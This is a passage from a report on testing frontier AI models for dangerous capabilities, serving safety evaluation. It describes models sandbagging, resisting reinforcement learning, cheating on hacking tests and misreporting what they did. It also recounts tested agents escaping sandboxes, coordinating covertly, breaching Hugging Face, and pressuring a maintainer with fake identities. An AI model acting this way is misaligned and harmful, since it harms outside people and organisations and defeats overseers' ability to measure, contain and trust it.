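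The age of the evidence limits how far a developer can rely on Active Site's result. Its participants used models from the summer of 2025, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run an eight-week trial for every model. The co-author proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests developers use in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second or third model in the same trial adds little to the total.

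He limits this proposal to releases that can be meaningfully reversed, where a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer needs the trial result before an open-weight release.

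## Drawing out a model's strongest performance

A test score depends on how the testers ran the model. A model's first answer comes from one wording of the question and one attempt, often without tools, and the model may refuse because it was trained to. Someone who wants harmful help can reword the question, try again, add tools and work around refusals. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, techniques for getting more out of a finished model can improve its performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A developer who skips them may greatly underestimate what the model can do.

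*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers on representative examples of a task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary. One such prompt is enough to prove that a model possesses an ability, but evaluators may fail to find one even when it exists.

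### Better instructions

The easiest form of elicitation is to rewrite the request. Testers can explain how the tools work, state what counts as success, ask the model to plan before it acts, or show it a few good answers to similar questions. Any user can do this without access to the weights, so testers have little reason to skip it. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic studied its failures on biology questions and changed the prompts in response, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

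Reading the failures also shows which ones reflect a real limitation of the model. In its guidelines for testing AI agents, METR (2024) calls a failure spurious if a small repair would fix it on almost every task. For example, a model may give up with most of its budget unused, or the test software may cut off part of the instructions. METR advises testers to repair such failures even in the final test, or to count the run as a success. A model that reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept has a real limitation, so that failure stays in the score. Some repairs help on one task but hurt on another. For instance, a model told to check every step may run out of budget before it finishes.

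Testers should develop their prompts on practice tasks that are separate from the scored tasks. Otherwise the prompts may suit only the scored tasks. The main weakness of prompting is that it has no clear stopping point, since a user may always find wording that the testers missed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a hacking task. If the attempts are independent, it will fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so it will succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Developers usually make fewer attempts. The Future of Life Institute lists 12 attempts per hacking challenge for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 10 to 50 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once about 22% of the time in 12 attempts and 64% of the time in 50.

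The 87% figure is useful only to someone who can recognise a success. An intruder can, but a beginner in biology usually can't. About two of the beginner's 100 answers are right, so picking one at random still gives a 2% chance of success. An imperfect check helps somewhat. One that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones leaves about seven answers, two of them right.

Testers also need the success rate for each task, not just the average. A 2% average success rate over 50 tasks may mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case repeated attempts will not solve any more tasks.

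*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how six models' scores on five tests changed when each model could submit answers repeatedly within one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even without that feedback, the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests, because models sometimes reached a right answer and then abandoned it. Reaching 90% of the total gain took three submissions on the mathematics and medical tests, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

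### Tools, agent software and larger budgets

A model that only writes text can't run a program to see whether it works. Agent software, often called a scaffold, runs the model in a loop, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. METR considers a test of an agent fair only if the model has at least room to reason step by step, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. AISI also sets up several copies of a model to criticise each other's work. Any serious test should include tools because real users have them, and because a model can use them to get round a weakness, for example by writing code to do arithmetic. But building good agent software takes skilled labour, and a low score may reflect poor software rather than a weak model.

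An agent also needs enough tokens to finish its task. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than usual, and the table shows the average gain across six models.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
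| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests improved little, partly because testers already used large budgets. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

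AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why performance on hacking tasks depends so heavily on the token budget. The compute an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, the institute's 20-hour practice attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a developer who tests new models with an old budget may miss much of their improvement.

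A tester can use the same budget for one long attempt or many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that short parallel attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its earlier changes, such as a computer it has already modified. If hacking is like those tasks, a tester with a practice network should favour long attempts.

### Versions without refusals

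OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a version with its refusals removed and some further training scored above the human experts' baseline on the same questions.

Developers make a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with nearly every request, which they can use for many different tests. For a hosted model, this version approximates what users could get if they found a way past the refusals. For an open-weight model, it approximates what they could get from a copy altered to remove the refusals, and people have published such copies of many earlier models. The helpful-only version still performs poorly if the model has learned to give weak answers instead of refusing.

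### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the task done well. A big advantage is that evaluators don't have to find the right prompt, because the training pushes the model towards good answers. They do need access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, as well as correct examples, which may be expensive or dangerous to produce. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. This hardly matters for an open-weight release, since an attacker could fine-tune the model too.

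Training a model to imitate people is a poor way to draw out its best performance when its best method differs from theirs. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes agents that checked their score about eight times as often as people did on a set of AI research tasks. Training these agents to work like people might have made them perform worse.

Reinforcement learning, the most demanding method, needs only a way to score attempts, so the model can find methods that no person would have shown it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that if the model still can't do the task after a serious attempt of this kind, a developer has much stronger grounds for saying that the ability is missing. The paper also warns that a model might resist the training. The method is expensive, and it can fail even when the model doesn't resist, because there is nothing to reward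 if the model never succeeds during training.

### When a tester may stop

Testers can stop once the model crosses the threshold with a valid result, since more effort could only raise the score. If the model remains below the threshold, METR's guidelines require testers, at a minimum, to fix all the spurious failures they found on the practice tasks and to address every major type of remaining failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing. Testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR recommends having another team try, which would test that claim. It describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

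AISI's work on budgets adds a numerical check on whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the score is a lower bound and the tester should continue. A flat curve is better evidence, but a time limit or poor agent software can also flatten it. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off, Sonnet apparently because it could go no further and Mythos because it had already completed most of the steps.

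The amount of effort should also depend on the threat model. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of likely misusers. If the model is hosted and the likely misuser is unskilled, good prompts, many attempts, ordinary tools and a version that doesn't refuse requests may be enough. If the model is open-weight and the likely misuser is a well-funded group, the developer also needs to use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since outsiders will improve their methods after release, METR recommends adding a safety margin to the measured score. METR (2024) ran early experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large the margin should be.

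### Models trained to hide an ability

When a model scores low on a test, the tester usually can't tell whether the elicitation failed or the model lacks the ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this problem by training a model to hide an ability. The model answered well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. Its answers with the password showed that it had the ability, so they could measure how much of it each elicitation method recovered without the password.

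Researchers used passwords to lock models' abilities in programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, however many examples the researchers added.

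Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the ability on some tasks, but only if the locked model's poor answers were sometimes right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reward. A tester may therefore want even a few mediocre examples before starting reinforcement learning.

The researchers used an artificial password to hide these abilities and showed the models good answers while locking them, so an ability that a model hides for other reasons might be harder to draw out. In a separate experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. Roger and Greenblatt also warned that their results offer little evidence about a company that wants to conceal an ability, since it could probably rig the fine-tuning.

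*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), used circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing, to make hidden abilities harder to recover. The team tested these models alongside ordinary password-locked ones. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both types of model, and combining several techniques worked better than using one. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only fine-tuning worked, including training against refusals. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, was ineffective. The team recommended fine-tuning wherever possible, or training against refusals if good examples are not available.

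Later work supports the first recommendation more than the second. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform and another team examined them. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Prompting was unreliable, and training against refusals failed, probably because these models imitated a weaker model by giving plausible answers rather than refusing. Training on examples from a different task also failed, which suggests that testers should fine-tune on the same kind of task they intend to score.

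Internal methods have also improved. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an intervention in the model's internal activity that did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models and also worked on programming. On three models from *The Elicitation Game*, it closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) reports that intervening on selected attention heads, small components of the network, revealed hidden abilities with little effect on accuracy when a model answers honestly. The paper still describes fine-tuning as a strong method that needs only a few correct examples. Fine-tuning on correct examples remains the sensible first choice, but testers with access to the weights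 now have good reason to try an internal method too before concluding that an ability is missing. All of these experiments used models that researchers had trained or instructed to hide something.

### Bounding a person and bounding the model

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that support different safety claims. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting it, adding tools or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model might do on its own if something in its deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. In the break-in example, the first kind concerns an intruder who uses the model to attack a company, while the second concerns a model that the company itself has deployed on its network.

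To estimate the most a human attacker could get from a model, the developer has a red team try to misuse it and checks that the team is at least as capable as the attacker. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. For a hosted model, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten access if the results get worse. For an open-weight model, the red team would have to match everything that researchers around the world later invent, which Redwood considers impractical.

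Even a capable red team may see only what the model does under test, so skill and numbers don't settle the claim about the model itself. Redwood describes two arguments a developer could make. The developer can prompt a helpful-only version, list the reasons the model might underperform, and argue that the helpful-only training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. That training would probably have exposed an aversion to harm and so removed it, but it might not have exposed sandbagging confined to a few important tests.

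The other argument relies on fine-tuning for the specific dangerous task. The developer has to show that any underperformance in the test would also have occurred in the training examples, and that training removed it there. This is hard to show with few examples. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the model might underperform only on a task in the test set, where training had no chance to correct it. The same set of tests can therefore provide strong evidence about human misuse and weak evidence about the model's own conduct.

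### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in two sizes. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues played the attacker with the larger one. They asked how dangerous it could become if a skilled group with plenty of computing power trained it for harm, and how that compared with what was already available. They assumed the group could do extensive further training but could not build a similar model from scratch. In Redwood's terms, they were trying to bound what people could do with the model.

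The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the team judged the model far below the High threshold there and did not expect some extra training to change that. The study compared the model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both studied domains, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

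In biology, the altered model improved substantially, both because it stopped refusing and because it became more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

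In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model still scored below o3. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which the original training had already tried to fix. The team estimated that repetition alone would let the model solve 75% of the professional-level contest problems, with about 367 attempts per problem. They thought a well-funded group might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter an intruder who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

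OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the altered model's score. Both findings contributed to the decision to release, after outside groups including METR had commented on the study.

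The team didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the study probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the study may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because its training sets were small and its agent software was simple. The team thought further pre-training might add knowledge that its own method could not. The result was a good estimate of what a capable attacker could do with the model in August 2025, but attackers will still be able to use copies downloaded then when methods improve.

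In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which also lists harmful fine-tuning among the misuse risks of open-weight models. It recommends more cautious thresholds than for hosted models, because developers can't restrict access after releasing the weights.

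### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an example of reasoning from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

The main objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the best open model scores 40. Each developer releases its model if it scores no more than four points above the best open model available. After five releases, each four points above the last, the best open model scores 60, even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

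A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies do not consistently specify which one they use. In the example, the fifth model adds four points over the baseline that includes existing models, but its increase over the baseline without modern AI would also include everything the earlier models had added.

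GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* questions the assumption that matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged. Accidents such as bad medical advice are likely to increase with the number of users, so a second model with weak protections adds harm even if it is no more capable than the first. GovAI also warns that standards can fall suddenly as well as gradually, because one company's retreat can lead many others to follow. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises judging risk relative to competitors because it relies on a changing baseline and on companies' own frameworks. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similar models without comparable evaluations. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that other people's conduct does not excuse endangering everyone, and that marginal-risk reasoning makes it harder for developers to agree on restraint.

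These objections show that a developer needs a fixed limit as well as the comparison. OpenAI applied both to gpt-oss, checking whether the altered model reached High and how it compared with its rivals. In the example, a fixed limit of 60 would stop the fifth release. Such a limit is harder to defend once another developer has released a model above it, because holding back then prevents much less harm. The limit therefore protects the public most when it binds the first developer to reach it.

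## When test results cannot be taken at face value

A fixed limit is useful only if the score that developers compare with it is accurate. Leaked answers and cheating usually make a model look more capable than it is, sandbagging makes it look less capable, and faulty test software can do either. Evaluation awareness mainly distorts tests of propensity, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Testers can rarely detect these problems from the score alone, so they also have to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did during a run.

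### Leaked questions and answers

A test leaks when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data, or when a model with a search tool finds them during the test. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can work out 40% of the rest, it will score 58% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40).

The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty after the developer has collected the training data. If the model scores 40% on those, the other 18 points probably came from the leak. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws for Astra was one such check. Such a check works only while the new questions stay private, and only if they are as hard as the old ones.

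Leaks make a model look more dangerous than it is, but they can also hide the danger of a newer model if a developer uses the inflated score as a baseline for marginal risk. For example, if an older public model scored 58% with leaks but would have scored 40% without them, a new model that scores 60% without leaks seems to add two points when the real increase is 20.

### Cheating

In a hacking test, a model is supposed to break into the target and nothing else. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and that reaches the goal by a route the task should not allow. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

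All five models in AISI's study tried to cheat. Each was run 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines that were not the target or probed the test software for the answer. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. Those rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs. AISI used a language model to flag attempts in the transcripts and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand. Because this monitor can miss attempts, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

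Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI takes this to mean that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, so a developer can't predict a model's cheating rate from its general ability.

Asking a model afterwards whether it broke the rules is an unreliable check. The models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they called it permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the step that broke the rules. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

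AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. Reviewing transcripts takes time that testers often lack before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

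Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch the model cheating. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs but cheated in 14 of those successes. Its success rate is 60% if the 14 count as successes, 46% if they count as failures and 53% if testers drop them (46 of 86). Any of these may differ from the model's success rate without cheating, because it might have been able to solve some of those 14 tasks the intended way. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. If there is no time for that, a developer trying to rule out a capability shouldn't rely on the 46%, which may be too low.

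### Faults in the test itself

A fault in the test can make a task impossible, and the model's failure then looks like a lack of ability. Testers should suspect a fault if every model fails a task or if many runs stop at the same point. They can catch many of these faults by having a person or a prepared program solve each task in the finished environment before any model tries it. Other faults make a task too easy, as when a setup error gave the Astra models extra access on the Zero Energy network.

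Impossible tasks may also lead models to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and obtained nothing, but AISI acknowledges that it could have worked against less carefully built systems.

### Tests that reached real systems

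In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies. The organisations had planned for different levels of internet access.

| Organisation | Access the testers intended | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access | The models found their own way out | Security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity |
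| Anthropic | No internet access | A setup error had left the connection open | Staff later searched stored transcripts |
| AISI | Open internet access | Agents used it against real people | General security monitoring raised an alert |

OpenAI (2026) attributes its July incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It was testing both with weakened refusals and without the filters it uses in its products. The models used a large amount of computing power to get out of the test environment. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took the solutions. OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond solving the test.

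Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped them. OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to it, tightened its infrastructure, which slowed research somewhat, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

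A test score is worthless if the model stole the solutions, but in this case the theft was strong evidence of hacking ability, because the models had broken into a real company with a security team, which the practice networks lacked. OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured in such tests carry over to real systems. An auditor who finds cheating should therefore discard the score but keep the transcript as evidence, since the cheating may have been harder than the task.

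OpenAI had an earlier warning, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, it accidentally gave some impossible tasks to models in training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the tendency to cheat remained. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

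*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a fault in the test setup led to Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not discovered until August.

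Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, though it depends on a Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

AISI gave the agents in its test internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

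Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents used. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions can't explain all of it.

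### When a model recognises a test

A propensity test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model behaves well because it has detected the test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since training may have taught the model to behave well only in situations that resemble tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2.8% of runs (0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10%). If its successor recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise the same, they will see misbehaviour in 1.45% of runs. The measured rate has nearly halved, but users who give either model real work would still see misbehaviour in about 10% of tasks.

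Testers can count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. The count misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, raised the subject less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a safety evaluation, though both could tell tests from real use when asked. A falling count is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less aware of being tested.

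Models can also find clues that testers didn't know they had left. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The July incident raised the opposite possibility, that a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They studied the models' actions and reasoning, and asked them about the limits of the task.

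Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attacks, this should have lowered the rate, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. Other developers' models showed similar but weaker results.

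Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result, since a model can always produce reasoning of that kind. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't recognise one.

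This uncertainty also affects the encouraging result from the replay, in which newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Both could contribute, as in the numerical example, and testers can't separate their effects using the attack rate alone. They would have to vary how real the situation looks while keeping the task the same, and see whether the newer models' behaviour changes.

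Two tests of propensity can also give opposite results. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never pursued the tempting targets that GPT-5.6 Sol often had. In September, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The situations differed, so both findings may be correct. But a developer who had run only the first test would have concluded that the problem was solved.

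Some behaviour appears only in longer and more varied work than a test can include. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests before deployment.

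### Sandbagging and resistance to training

Testers should suspect sandbagging when, for example, a model fails easy questions but answers harder ones, or improves sharply after training on a few examples. Neither is proof, since the easy questions may be flawed and training can teach the model new abilities.

Reinforcement learning doesn't settle the matter either, because it can reinforce only what the model tries. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts had in common. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will have at least one success in about a third of them. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand will contain a success.

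A model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports the first experiments on whether models can do this. The researchers trained reasoning models to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. They counted a model as resisting if its score stayed near the suppressed level. The tasks covered biosecurity and AI research, and the biosecurity setup imitated the one OpenAI had used to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss.

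The models successfully resisted in both areas while performing normally on related tasks. Some resisted only in certain contexts, and their scores on other tasks held steady or rose. This kind of training had mostly recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models. The new models reasoned about their tasks and followed a deliberate strategy, which may explain why they could resist it.

Monitors could detect the resistance from a model's reasoning or from its actions alone. Adding random noise to a model's parameters also exposed it, because noise normally lowers performance and an unusual response can indicate that the model is suppressing something. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless, well-executed examples of the task quickly restored the hidden abilities. These results apply to fairly simple forms of resistance that researchers had built in, and a model that developed its own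 might be harder to catch.

The researchers also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist training. Given enough information about their training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about holding back, more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the instructions stated it. But they did not tend to act on this reasoning. To defeat the training, a model would have to know that it is being trained, be inclined to think strategically, find a workable plan, carry it out consistently, and keep doing so under pressure from the rewards. The researchers found signs of the early steps, but only the models deliberately trained to resist completed the last one.

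If a model resists training, reinforcement learning can fail to draw out an ability that the model has. The reward curve doesn't reveal the cause, because a flat line can mean inability, a badly designed reward or resistance. Partial resistance is even harder to spot, because the score rises for a while and then settles below what the model could reach. A developer who wants to treat a failed training run as evidence that an ability is missing should also try fine-tuning the model on correct examples and have someone examine its attempts.

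### Realistic tests and sealed tests

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) announced that most testing could resume because three promised changes were in place. AISI had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of test runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

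Live monitoring may be the most valuable of these changes, because almost all of the delay in stopping the agents' unsanctioned activity was in noticing it. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, but AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test AI agents' hacking abilities. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limit its permissions, use login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's agents were not explicitly told to leave outsiders alone, because evaluators had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. The replay suggests that such an instruction might not have been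 enough.

All these controls make tests less realistic. An agent with open internet access can look up documentation, download tools and choose its own route, as an attacker would. Without access, it may fail because it lacks a tool that an attacker could quickly download, so the test underestimates the threat. A sealed network may also look artificial and so be easier to recognise as a test. But open access exposes outsiders to harm and lets the model search for leaked answers. CSIS concludes that safe tests can't fully reproduce real systems and, after the containment failures, shouldn't try to.

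The choice depends partly on what the testers want to measure. If the model is trying to succeed, a capability test loses fairly little by running on a sealed network stocked with the usual tools and documents, because it matters less whether the model recognises the test. Propensity tests need more realism, but the people and companies in them can be simulated, as in AISI's replay. It remains uncertain whether the model takes them to be real, and monitored use inside the developer's own company gives better evidence of this than a more dangerous test would.

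A sealed test environment also has to keep the model being tested from getting out. OpenAI's environment had no direct internet access, and Anthropic's testers thought theirs had none. A network that contained earlier models may not contain the next one, so testers need to check it again whenever models get better at hacking. They can also estimate what a sealed test misses by giving a model the same harmless tasks with and without a restricted set of outside resources. If the scores barely differ, they have little reason to open the network for the dangerous tasks.

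## Testing for content that is illegal to generate

Auditors usually test a model by asking it for harmful output and inspecting the result. With child sexual abuse material, the request itself can be a crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and several other jurisdictions treat an attempt to generate it as unlawful, whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails. Running the test on a sealed network, as auditors can do to contain a hacking test, does not make it lawful.

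This prevents developers from testing their own safeguards. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies can't tell when their safeguards fail or confirm that a fix has worked. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, add that no public benchmark exists, that most organisations can't lawfully access real examples, and that people who review such material risk lasting psychological harm.

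### What the lawful methods can show

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in concepts | Whether a safeguard stops a harmless combination of the same kind | Whether it stops the prohibited one |
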